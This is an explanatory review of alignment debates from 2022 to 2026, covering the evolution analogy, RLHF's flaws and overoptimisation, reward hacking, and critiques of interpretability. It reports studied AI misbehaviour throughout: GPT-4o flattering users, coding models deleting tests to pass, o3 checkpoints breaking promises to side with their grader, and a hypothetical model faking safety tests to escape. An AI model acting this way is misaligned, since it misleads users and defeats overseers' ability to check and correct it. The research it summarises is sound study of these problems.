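Training rewards what an AI does, and many different goals can lead to the same behaviour. Yudkowsky's main example is evolution, which selected people's ancestors only for spreading their genes, yet produced people who invented contraception. He also argued more generally that training corrects false beliefs, because they lead to wrong predictions, but may not correct a wrong goal, because an AI with that goal may still do everything its developers reward.

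Christiano accepted much of this. He agreed that training an AI to maximise a reward doesn't generally make it want the reward, and that a sufficiently capable AI with almost any goal would behave well in training to protect its influence. But he thought animal breeding was a better comparison than natural selection, because developers can choose what to select for. He thought people bred to be friendly and accept correction would probably stay that way across the present range of human behaviour, though the method might fail far beyond it.

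Quintin Pope made the most detailed attack on the evolution example in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), a response to a podcast interview. He argued that evolution had much less control over human values than developers have over an AI's. Evolution acts on the genome, which determines how a brain learns but contains very little of what it learns. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, directly adjusts the numbers that store what the network has learned.

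Pope also thinks people have misread the best-known illustration, the human love of ice cream. On the usual account, evolution "trained" people to want honey and gazelle meat, and they wanted something else once they were "deployed" in a world with freezers. Pope replies that people today, who did not grow up on the savannah, eat ice cream, find it rewarding and want more. He counts ancestral and modern people as two separate training runs with different rewards, so he thinks the comparison reveals little about how one trained AI would behave in a new situation. He concludes that developers should avoid rewarding bad actions, which he admits is hard when nobody knows exactly what a reward model rewards.

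If Pope is right, Yudkowsky has lost his main example, but his general reason still holds, because an AI could have the wrong goal and do well in training whether or not evolution is a good comparison. Pope bases his optimism on other grounds, mainly the huge number of examples of human values in the text AIs learn from. He put the chance of doom at about 5%.

Yudkowsky commented that Pope's post was "kinda long" and asked for its strongest point. Pope named his argument about whether current AIs improve themselves, but said he would most like a response on evolution. Yudkowsky answered the first, saying that Pope had misunderstood him, and Pope added the correction to his post. Yudkowsky also said that critics should take on an item from his list instead of an unrehearsed podcast. Pope had done that seven months earlier in a post on the item about evolution, which had received less than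 5% as many comments as his post on the podcast got in a day.

Soares's point about culture comes closest to answering Pope, although Soares made it before Pope wrote. If an AI gains most of its abilities outside training, developers' control over training matters less. Pope later argued in another post that human evolution gives no reason to expect a sharp left turn. The DeepMind team largely agreed with Yudkowsky that training an AI on a goal doesn't ensure that it adopts that goal, but its members disagreed about whether developers can control which goals it adopts. Two of them thought interpretability might make this possible.

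### Checking work that people could not have done

Several proposals would have AI systems do alignment research and people check it. Yudkowsky thinks this fails when the help would matter most. He argued that if people could follow every effect of an AI's plan, they could have worked out most of the plan themselves. He compared a plan they couldn't follow to the design of an air conditioner shown to someone in the thirteenth century. That person could study every part and still not know why cold air comes out, because the machine depends on physics they haven't learned. A deceptive AI could exploit the same ignorance in its reviewers.

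Christiano called this "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", because checking an idea is much easier than coming up with it in nearly every research field. He also expected AI systems to become better than people at research at about the same time as they become better than people at manipulation, or sooner if developers train them mainly for research. Developers could also train other AIs to look for flaws in the work.

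Christiano doesn't believe people can check everything. The ELK report he co-wrote describes tampering that people wouldn't recognise however long they studied the AI's plan, and he cites that difficulty in the same post. The theorems about debate also suggest that long, fragile arguments are hard to check. So the question is whether most results in alignment research are easy to check. Yudkowsky and Christiano each gave an opinion, but neither gave much evidence.

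### The list four years later

In spring 2026, "Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026", by a LessWrong user called lc who is not an alignment researcher, compared the list with four years of progress. lc still agreed with most of the items, but thought events had favoured Christiano. AI had improved without a sudden jump, and had become useful for research through training on many short tasks, as Christiano had expected. AI agents also accepted new instructions in the middle of a job, which looked like evidence against Yudkowsky's claim that capable systems will naturally resist correction. lc complained that Yudkowsky's arguments depended mostly on phrases such as "sufficiently powerful".

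In the comments, readers disagreed about what these observations show. One wrote that Christiano's record is not spotless, since he had lost a bet about AI's performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The same commenter said Christiano now gave only a 40% chance to a slow takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Another expected AI agents to resist correction more as they became more coherent. Readers also disputed whether models care about the world or only about signals such as approval, and lc admitted to attacking a straw man on this point. One reader cited signs that current models seek the appearance of success. Another replied that developers had already reduced this, since newer models less often delete all the tests to get a passing result.

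The longest argument was about Yudkowsky's claim that an AI trained to solve useful problems will also become able to solve problems people don't want it to solve. He had written that nobody can build a system that drives red cars but not blue ones. lc thought he was wrong in the way that matters, because companies were spending billions of dollars to train models in particular skills, and the models improved much faster at those skills than at others. lc concluded that developers could train models specifically for safety work, such as catching other models that cheat.

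Oliver Habryka replied that programming, the skill companies had trained hardest, is among the skills people should worry about most, because it speeds up AI development. He said models were far worse at alignment research. Developers could push one skill slightly ahead of the rest, he argued, but large gains came from improving models at everything, so models that got better at programming also got better at law. He added that AI development may need only work that is easy to check, whereas alignment needs a lot of work that isn't. This is the best reply to Christiano's claim about checking, because it accepts that checking is often easy but denies that it is easy for much of the work alignment requires.

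lc asked why companies would pay for so many kinds of training if practice at maths also improved a model's legal work. A third commenter mostly sided with lc, saying that reinforcement learning had carried over to other tasks less than they had thought possible. Another pointed to published examples of AI systems doing safety research, including one that discovered new ways to attack language models. Habryka didn't consider these central examples of the work needed to align a superintelligence. lc suggested asking someone at an AI company how much training in programming improves other skills, since the companies had surely measured it. This part of the disagreement is therefore testable, and the figures probably exist, but outsiders can't see them.

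*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) also uses Yudkowsky's list as a record of what researchers feared in 2022. Its author, who has followed the field since 2009, thinks most of the fears are still valid but that language models have removed a few. For example, in 2022 it seemed hopeless to write down human values in enough detail for a machine, but language models learn them from text and can answer subtle questions about them. The author points out that an AI can understand these values without caring about them, and that the remaining danger comes from such an AI. The author's estimate of the risk has at least halved, yet they guess that researchers have done only 10% to 20% of the work and probably won't finish in time.

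Some researchers have become much more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He believes that no single new model will gain a decisive advantage, so developers can fail many times and learn from their mistakes. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress.

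The less optimistic researchers whom Transformer quotes accept the good news. Jan Leike of Anthropic agrees that developers can improve their safeguards a little with each model, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research says that basic methods for supervising AI have worked better than he expected. But Leike said that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman yet, and Greenblatt expects many methods to break down once models are far more capable than people. Stuart Russell thinks that safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation. Garriga-Alonso's optimism depends on progress staying gradual as models become superhuman, the stage that worries Leike and Greenblatt, and earlier models can't show whether it will.

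### What evidence each side could accept

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argued that Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't contain the evidence needed to support its title. Their own title makes the stronger claim that no observation could show the book's prediction to be wrong. They have a stake in this, since they run an AI company and say their critics accuse them of working towards the end of the world.

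Yudkowsky's objection could in principle be proved wrong, since he wrote in 2022 that if a powerful AGI leaves any survivors, someone has solved alignment. But if he is right, people would find out too late to use the information, so it matters more what would count as evidence beforehand. Soares said that his view does not predict "all that much more advance evidence than we've got already". If so, good behavior from models is no evidence against his view, and bad behavior is little evidence for it.

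One commenter on lc's post illustrated the problem with four successive models. The first three pass their safety tests. The fourth is only slightly more capable, but capable enough to fake the tests and escape. Yudkowsky and Garriga-Alonso would both have expected the first three results. A better test would use a system that could take over and knows it, but nobody could run that test safely. Passing it would also be inconclusive, because an AI that wanted to take over might wait.

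lc's complaint about vague wording is only partly fair. Yudkowsky did describe what he meant by a dangerous AI. One of his examples is an AI that could break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. People could check for that ability. But he didn't say when it would appear, so each harmless generation of models can be taken to show that the danger lies further ahead.

Evidence that should make the optimists less confident could appear before any disaster. Yudkowsky warned that a problem might return in a more capable model after developers had trained it away, and that a rapid gain in ability might break several safeguards at once. Either could happen in a model too weak to take over, and would count against the idea that developers can update safety methods as they go. If neither happens over several large gains in ability, that should count somewhat against Yudkowsky's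 view, though Soares's remark suggests that he would give it little weight.

It is harder to say what would change the pessimists' minds. Soares said it would be "an enormous advance" to build an AGI that reliably kept maximising the amount of diamond in the universe after a rapid increase in its abilities, but again, people could observe this only after the dangerous step. He was more encouraging about John Wentworth's research into whether different minds naturally form the same concepts. He expected it to fail, but thought success would solve a large part of the problem. Researchers could make progress on that question with today's systems.

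In 2022, Christiano offered to make competing predictions on any question Yudkowsky thought would favour his own way of thinking. Yudkowsky made at least one forecast with a deadline. That September he opened a prediction market on whether researchers would understand any useful pattern inside a large language model by the end of 2026. To count, the pattern's meaning had to be one that would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. He bet the probability down to 25%. A "yes" would suggest he had been too pessimistic about interpretability, but not that anyone can align a superintelligence. A "no" would be harder to interpret, because language models might not contain any such patterns.

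Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that he knows of no particularly compelling argument that AI systems will end up with catastrophically different goals by default. But he thinks the existing arguments make this outcome plausible enough to justify a significant effort to prevent it.

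## Reinforcement learning from human feedback: objections accepted while use spread, 2023 to 2026

Debate and ELK were still research projects when critics found problems with them, but by 2023 companies were selling products trained with RLHF. OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat all relied on it when 32 researchers published the best-known list of its flaws, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023). The researchers wrote that research and product teams already knew about many of these flaws. Companies kept using RLHF while they tried to fix it.

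### From comparisons to a trained model

In RLHF, the reward model learns from people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. It usually gives each answer a score, and a gap of 2 points between two answers means that a rater should prefer the higher-scoring one about 88% of the time. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward-model score − *λ* × KL divergence from the starting model

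The second term penalises the model for drifting from its earlier outputs, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Casper and colleagues note that without such a penalty, language models often learn to write nonsense that scores well.

Suppose the starting model gives a plain answer half the time and a flattering answer the other half, and the reward model scores the plain answer 1 and the flattering answer 2. The objective is highest when the probability of each answer is proportional to its starting probability times *e* raised to the power score/*λ*. The trained model then gives the flattering answer 73% of the time with *λ* = 1, and 98% of the time with *λ* = 0.25. The penalty limits how far the model moves towards answers the reward model scores highly, but it doesn't correct the scores if they favour the wrong answers.

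### Twenty-three flaws

Casper and colleagues listed 23 flaws in RLHF. They labelled a flaw "tractable" if developers could address it by doing RLHF better, and "fundamental" if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. They admitted that the distinction is soft. For example, they labelled raters' simple mistakes tractable because developers can clearly reduce them, though nobody can eliminate them.

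| Where the flaw arises | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 6 | 4 |
| Reward model | 1 | 4 |
| Training the language model | 4 | 2 |
| Training the reward model and language model together | 2 | 0 |

Some flaws in human feedback come from limits on what raters can see. In one experiment, people judged a robotic hand from flat images, and the hand learned to move between the viewer and the object instead of towards it, because the raters couldn't tell the difference. Better images would fix that. But in another study, people with unlimited time still missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries, and Casper and colleagues described the difficulty of judging hard tasks as fundamental.

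Comparisons also discard information. Suppose a rater always values type A answers at 1. The rater values type B answers at 10 when they notice what is good about them, which happens 40% of the time, and at 0 otherwise. The rater will prefer A in 60% of comparisons, even though B's average value is 4. In three well-known projects, raters agreed with each other or with the researchers only 63% to 77% of the time. A single reward model treats such disagreement as noise, so the majority's preference wins.

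### How too much training lowers quality

One of the fundamental flaws is that a model trained hard to score well on an imperfect reward model gets worse by the standard the reward model was meant to represent. Researchers call this overoptimisation, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to rate answers throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those comparisons. They then optimised a language model for a proxy's score and measured how the gold score changed.

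The simplest way to optimise is best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score, or true reward, followed this law:

true reward = *d*(*a* − *bd*)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, *a* is how quickly quality improves at first, and *b* is how quickly the proxy's errors catch up. The starting model's reward is set to 0. Take *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1:

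| *d* | KL divergence (*d*²) | Gain (*ad*) | Loss (*bd*²) | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 25 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 49 | 7 | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The slope of the curve is *a* − 2*bd*, which reaches zero at *d* = *a*/2*b* = 5, where the answers are best. At *d* = 10 all the improvement is gone, and beyond that the answers are worse than they were before optimisation. The proxy's score rises throughout, so a developer who watches only that score sees what looks like steady progress.

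These values of *a* and *b* are only an illustration. Best-of-*n* drifts slowly, and reaching *d* = 5 would require choosing among about 200 billion answers. Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000, or *d* ≈ 3.2. With a worse proxy the peak can come much sooner, such as at *d* = 2, or about 150 answers, if *b* is 0.25. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for 60,000. They calculated *d* with the 2020 formula, which Schaeffer and colleagues say gives only a loose upper bound. The true distances may therefore be shorter, but quality still rises and then falls as *n* grows.

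Ordinary random error in the proxy can't fully explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the true score plus a bell-shaped error that varies just as much. An answer that scores 4 points above average will then tend to be only 2 points better than average, because choosing high scores also selects lucky errors. True quality would still rise, at half the rate of the score. Since it fell, Gao and colleagues concluded that the errors must be of a more harmful kind or that something else was also going wrong.

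When Gao and colleagues switched from best-of-*n* to reinforcement learning, quality again rose and then fell, though with a different formula. The KL penalty, the standard safeguard, didn't raise the peak. It worked like stopping training early, although they warned that other settings might give a different result. Larger reward models and more comparisons did lead to better answers.

Some developers have since dropped the separate reward model and trained the language model directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found overoptimisation with this approach too, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers didn't remove the problem and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026)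 notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for how the curve depends on the amount of human feedback, which a developer would need to decide how much feedback to buy. Developers now accept that quality will eventually fall and try to stop in time, but finding the peak takes the same expensive human judgement that the reward model was supposed to replace.

### A model that flattered its users

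In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had begun to flatter users and encourage their doubts and anger. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update had done well in automated evaluations and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and it released the update anyway.

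Casper and colleagues had described the failure behind GPT-4o's flattery two years earlier, as a case of misleading the human judge, and had called it fundamental. Critics dispute the best-known experiment on whether RLHF makes models better at misleading people, but the evidence from GPT-4o doesn't depend on that experiment, because OpenAI itself traced the flattery partly to user ratings. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release. Those changes make it more likely that someone will notice the flaw, but they don't remove people's tendency to reward agreement.

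### Replacing the human rater

Developers can rely less on human raters, as Anthropic began doing in 2022 with constitutional AI. People write a list of principles, an AI model compares answers according to those principles, and the reward model learns from its choices. An AI rater doesn't get tired or cut corners to earn more from per-example pay, so this addresses some of the flaws that Casper and colleagues called tractable. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) already described AI feedback as a successful way to fine-tune language models.

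But an AI rater makes mistakes too, and a model in training can learn to exploit them, as the Gemini model did when it impersonated its judge. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem when they trained a small Claude model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They rewarded it first for how concerning its findings were, then for whether it caught a behaviour they had planted, and it learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. They got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same target, the form of feedback RLHF had used from the start. Results improved further when they mixed in targets with nothing to find, and the small model then scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the much larger Opus 4.6.

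For some tasks, developers can replace the rater with a program that gives the reward automatically, by checking the answer to a maths problem or running tests on code. In the maths experiment by Kenton and colleagues, this worked better than any version with an AI judge. People's inability to judge difficult maths fits the definition of a fundamental flaw, because developers overcame it with a method that is not RLHF. Automatic checking helps much less with requests for advice, where no program can check the answer.

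Automatic checks can also be fooled. A coding model may pass the tests without writing a working program. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) write in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that recent frontier models still cheat in this way, as shown by the documents that companies publish with them. Developers can add a monitor that spots cheating and takes away the reward, but the model may then learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Hu and colleagues propose letting the model learn from the cheating that the monitor catches, but only in a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. In their experiments, this also removed some cheating that the monitor had missed. They have tried it only with small models and simple monitors.

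*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarises a 2025 study by Anthropic researchers, in which models that learned to cheat in the company's real coding exercises also became willing to sabotage work and help malicious users. Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, telling the model during training that cheating is allowed (inoculation prompting), and using RLHF on a wide range of safety examples. The method that Casper and colleagues criticised was therefore one of the remedies. The UK's AI Security Institute later repeated the experiment with open models and got them to cheat consistently. The post's own experiment, as its title indicates, produced cheating without the egregious misbehaviour.

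Automatic rewards also haven't solved mode collapse, the tendency of reinforcement learning to narrow the range of a model's outputs. Casper and colleagues called it tractable and noted that it can be useful. For example, a model that is 90% sure the answer is yes should always say "probably", rather than say yes nine times in ten and no the tenth time. But mode collapse does harm if a model settles on one way of solving problems and stops trying others. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) analyses this under automatically checked rewards and calls it "catastrophic strategy collapse". In its equations, a solution's probability changes in proportion to how likely the solution already is. If two solutions are equally good, and the model gives one 30% of the time and the other 1%, the first solution's probability rises thirty times as much. Researchers were still proposing ways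 to prevent mode collapse three years after Casper and colleagues called it tractable.

### Models that side with their grader

A model can also learn the wrong goal when every reward is correct. Casper and colleagues labelled this problem fundamental too, and mentioned a hypothetical case in which a system trained with RLHF comes to pursue the process that gives out rewards. Jérémy Scheurer, one of the survey's 32 authors, later helped look for this in a real model. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed only at capabilities, with no safety training.

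It is hard to tell whether a model is acting on what its developers intend or on what its grader rewards, because the two usually coincide. To separate them, Højmark and colleagues trained one copy of the model on invented articles and textbooks stating that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained a second copy on documents stating the reverse. Simply telling the models might not have worked, because a capable model may not believe the claim or may recognise it as a test. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then found it couldn't finish its coding task without it.

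| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader wanted honesty, so someone who tested it only under that belief would have thought training had improved it. The differences are more reliable than the percentages, because the documents discussed honesty so much that they made some of the models more honest in general.

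Højmark and colleagues also instilled beliefs about trivial matters of coding style. On average over 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users and developers as training went on, though the trend was stronger in some than in others. The results changed much less when the documents set users against developers, with no grader involved. To check the method, the team applied it to an open model that another group had trained to cheat. That model shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, reports that a second cheating model shifted far less. This matched the other group's view that the second model had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

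These results show that ordinary training for capability can produce the problem, but not how the o3 that OpenAI released would behave, because that model had safety training. The usual remedy for a wrong goal is to train on more varied examples, so that the wrong goal leads to mistakes that training can correct. But a model that correctly guesses what each grader will reward makes no such mistakes, and it may also do well on alignment tests for the same reason.

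### How unrewarded traits spread

Training can strengthen a trait that nobody chose to reward. Suppose half of a model's answers sound confident. The confident answers are right 60% of the time and the others 40%, and the developer rewards only correct answers. If the next version gives each kind of answer in proportion to the reward it received, the confident share rises from 50% to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.20) = 60%. This is a simple case of the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the average of a trait.

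*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on features inside a language model as the model trained on school-level maths problems. Features that were more active when the model answered correctly generally became more active over the first three to five training steps, although the reward depended only on whether the answer was right. Features associated with wrong answers generally became less active.

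Reward-seeking can spread this way. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research set out a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Their framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across all tasks. For instance, a trick for passing one kind of coding test helps in one of a hundred training tasks, whereas working out what the grader rewards helps in all of them. *Physics of RL* reached a similar conclusion from a toy model, in which reward-seeking could dominate after training, however unlikely it was at the start, if the tasks were varied enough. If this holds for real models, the variety that developers add to prevent one kind of wrong goal makes another, reward-seeking, more likely.

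Developers can also reward good traits directly. In 2026 OpenAI trained a model on realistic situations that called for it to be truthful and accept correction, and its scores improved on a range of alignment tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reported the same result for one open model, which also became harder to corrupt by asking it to play a bad character. The results for other models were much weaker, perhaps because the training data was not good enough or because newer models had less room to improve. Higher scores alone can't show whether such a model has become more honest or has learned that graders reward honesty.

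### Did RLHF research speed up AI?

Other critics object that RLHF worked too well, because it turned language models into products that people wanted. Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that alignment researchers did a great deal to advance AI at both companies and at Anthropic. He writes that researchers such as Christiano and Irving had theories about how to supervise superhuman AI, but that most of their engineering went into RLHF. That work led to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. Ngo thinks someone who wanted only more capable AI would have done little of this work differently.

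Ngo traces ChatGPT to the same people's projects. Some alignment researchers joined OpenAI's WebGPT project because they thought letting models look things up online would make them more honest. A team member described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". At DeepMind, Irving started work on the company's first large language model and then led development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, said of that project, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

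In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano stood by his reasons for developing RLHF, which he had seen as a first step towards supervising work that people can't judge. He thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it to imitate good conversations, without any reinforcement learning. He also argued that holding back would create an "overhang". If nobody used RLHF, people would underestimate what AI could do, and progress would be slower for a while and then speed up abruptly when they realized their mistake. Similarly, he thought it would be much better if training a transformative AI cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because a field that still spends little can increase its spending very fast.

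Ngo disputes both parts of this defence. Against the first, he cites OpenAI's report that raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. He says OpenAI had trained the larger model on good examples without RLHF. Barnes told him that this comparison probably makes RLHF look better than it is, since OpenAI had trained the small model to please the same raters. He also mentions an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which produced unhinged replies and, he says, had no RLHF.

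On overhangs, Ngo starts from the simplest model of progress, in which doing something earlier leaves more time to build on it. An overhang argument works only if something else, such as the supply of chips, will hold AI back later. But safety researchers have used such arguments to defend speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness, and if they speed up everything, nothing will be left to hold AI back. Ngo adds that Christiano and others now take seriously the possibility that AI could improve itself rapidly through software alone, in which case a shortage of chips wouldn't slow it much.

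The evidence supports Ngo's claim that RLHF helped to make chatbots useful. It is weaker for the claim that AI would be much less advanced today if Christiano had worked on something else, because other researchers might have developed the method a year or two later. Ngo says he isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world, but he is confident that people who tend to achieve the opposite of their stated goals, a tendency he calls "pessimization", shouldn't have great power. He includes himself in the criticism, and recalls that he voted down a post critical of OpenAI's place in the field because he was afraid of alienating the company.

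The first replies under Ngo's post were mostly about his advice that researchers should be willing to give up money and prestige. A commenter from the research group ACS said its members had done so. In early 2023 they discussed several easy ways to make language models more capable, including giving them space to write out their thoughts, and published none of them. The commenter said that nobody gives credit for papers researchers decide not to write, and that the group had trouble keeping staff and raising money. The commenter also pointed out that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Ngo's examples of integrity, got much of his audience by joining OpenAI before leaving in protest.

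Another commenter answered that anyone who really believes faster AI could kill them should find it easy to turn the money down. The first commenter replied that people seldom knowingly trade safety for money, because their beliefs shift until the well-paid work seems harmless or even helpful, and that clever people find better justifications. Ngo said that he was mainly trying to influence a few leaders, who could make it easier for everyone else. Someone objected that the leaders he praised had gained their influence by making the mistakes he was warning against.

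Ngo withdrew one claim from his post, that Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, had been unwilling to hold back an influential paper on how models improve with scale. He gives Christiano some credit for writing a retrospective at all, though he finds it defensive, and says almost none of the field's other leading figures have done the same. Irving came closest when he explained why he had moved to the UK's AI Security Institute. He wrote that safety work inside AI companies makes AI safer but also speeds up its development. He thought the arguments for doing it anyway were often correct, but "found them uneasy to live in day to day".

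## Interpretability: from a disputed critique to a change of course, 2023 to 2026

RLHF evaluates a model only by its outputs, so a model that behaves well just to please its grader can pass. Mechanistic interpretability might solve this problem by showing why the model behaves well. In August 2023, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that this hope and most other hopes for interpretability had little support. Segerie taught AI safety courses and regretted having steered many students towards interpretability.

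Segerie began by criticising a list of 20 ways interpretability might reduce risk. Its author, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, commented on Segerie's draft. Segerie's general rule was that whatever people hoped to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it. He wrote that if DeepMind announced it had caught a language model deceiving people, it would most likely have found the deception through ordinary prompting.

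### Looking for deception inside a model

Nanda had suggested that researchers might detect deception by examining random parts of a model and working out what they do. Segerie didn't see how this would work. In one of the best-known studies of this kind, researchers worked out how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, chooses "Mary" over "John" to complete a sentence that mentions both. Their explanation covers only a single word and leaves out why those two names were the candidates. Segerie thought that more explanations like this would reveal nothing about deception.

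A more systematic plan is to list every feature in a model (a pattern of activity that represents something) and check the list for dangerous ones. Segerie objected that a feature isn't dangerous in itself. A feature that responds to guns might belong to a model planning violence or to one that can recognise a gun in a photograph. Dangerous abilities such as hacking also depend on many features that are harmless on their own, and removing those would make the model less useful.

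A model may not be thinking about deception when researchers examine it. Segerie quoted Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, who noted that a factory cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle. In the same way, a model might behave well because it is being watched, and form a plan to seize power only when it gets the chance. Hubinger had also ranked interpretability tools on eight levels and thought only levels seven and eight would help against deception, while Segerie put the field at level two.

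Segerie was just as sceptical about using interpretability to predict what future systems will do. Researchers had usually discovered a surprising behaviour first and explained it afterwards. For example, they kept testing whether models could continue a repeated sequence, and noticed that models suddenly learn to do this partway through training. They then used interpretability to identify the components responsible. He thought that reading new papers on AI capabilities would be a better way to learn what the next models could do.

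Segerie also argued that interpretability could do harm by giving developers a false sense of control or helping them build more capable models. He thought too many newcomers were choosing it. At ARENA, a training course in AI safety, 14 of the 16 final projects in June 2023 were about interpretability. Someone who had run the course replied that the projects were meant to teach engineering, and that interpretability suited this well. Segerie preferred monitoring the reasoning that models write out, testing for dangerous capabilities, and working on regulation and public understanding.

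### Three replies

Richard Ngo's "strong disagree" got the most votes of any comment on the Alignment Forum. He thought Segerie was asking the wrong question of basic science, since nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was. Ngo thought interpretability was the best chance of understanding how deep learning works, and that this was reason enough to do it. But he agreed that too many junior researchers were probably choosing it.

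Segerie answered that this argument would justify any research, and that people can compare research programmes only by looking at their particular difficulties. Ngo replied that much of the post took the form "I don't see how", and that nobody would see how until someone had invented the technique. Each has a point. Ngo's argument gives a reason to support a field before it has any uses, but no way to decide how much support to give or what result should persuade people to stop.

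Rohin Shah, speaking for himself rather than DeepMind, gave a more practical defence. He saw interpretability as a source of tools for other alignment methods. In a debate, for instance, a debater might use it to check what its opponent was really thinking about, although Shah wasn't sure how much this would add to cross-examination. Interpretability might also identify the one fact a model's decision depends on, which would help testers design situations that expose mistakes. After an accident, it might show whether the model had deceived anyone or just lacked information.

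Shah was already losing interest in working out by hand how models do small, artificial tasks. He wanted researchers to try interpretability on practical problems, such as fixing a fault in a model, because people who don't understand what the model is doing will fail at the task. He also pointed out that most of Segerie's complaints about harm would apply to any technique for building aligned models.

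Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agreed with much of the critique. He thought mechanistic interpretability would have to meet a very ambitious standard to be useful. Researchers would need to be able to pick almost any part of a model at random and explain 90% of what training had put there. By this he meant roughly that a model rebuilt from their explanations should work as well as one trained with 90% as much computing power.

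This standard is much harder to meet than it sounds, because most of the improvement comes early in training, and even a small model trained with little compute can do fairly well. Greenblatt cited a well-known study of how an image model detects curves, whose explanation recovered about half of the performance. He estimated that this was well under 10% of what training had contributed. The researchers had also chosen which part of the model to explain, and he expected a random part to be harder to explain.

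Greenblatt also estimated how long a full explanation of a model would be. Human concepts might make the explanation a thousand times shorter than the model, but for a model with a trillion parameters it would still be about a billion bits long. At 10 bits per word, that is 100 million words, or 200,000 pages.

Hubinger thought Segerie had not been critical enough of the alternatives. A model can deceive without writing its deception down, so monitoring its written reasoning could miss it, and Hubinger thought good safety tests would probably need interpretability. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher considering more work on interpretability, later read the post to see whether it would dissuade him. He reported that it mostly hadn't, because much of it showed only that existing work was unimpressive, and researchers could do better work. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*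 called the post largely good and well argued but rejected its conclusion.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Soon after these exchanges, many researchers turned to a tool that seemed to address part of the critique. A model's internal activity is recorded as a long list of numbers, and the model stores more concepts than there are numbers in the list by giving each concept its own combination of them. Researchers call this superposition, and because of it they can't list a model's concepts by inspecting the numbers one at a time.

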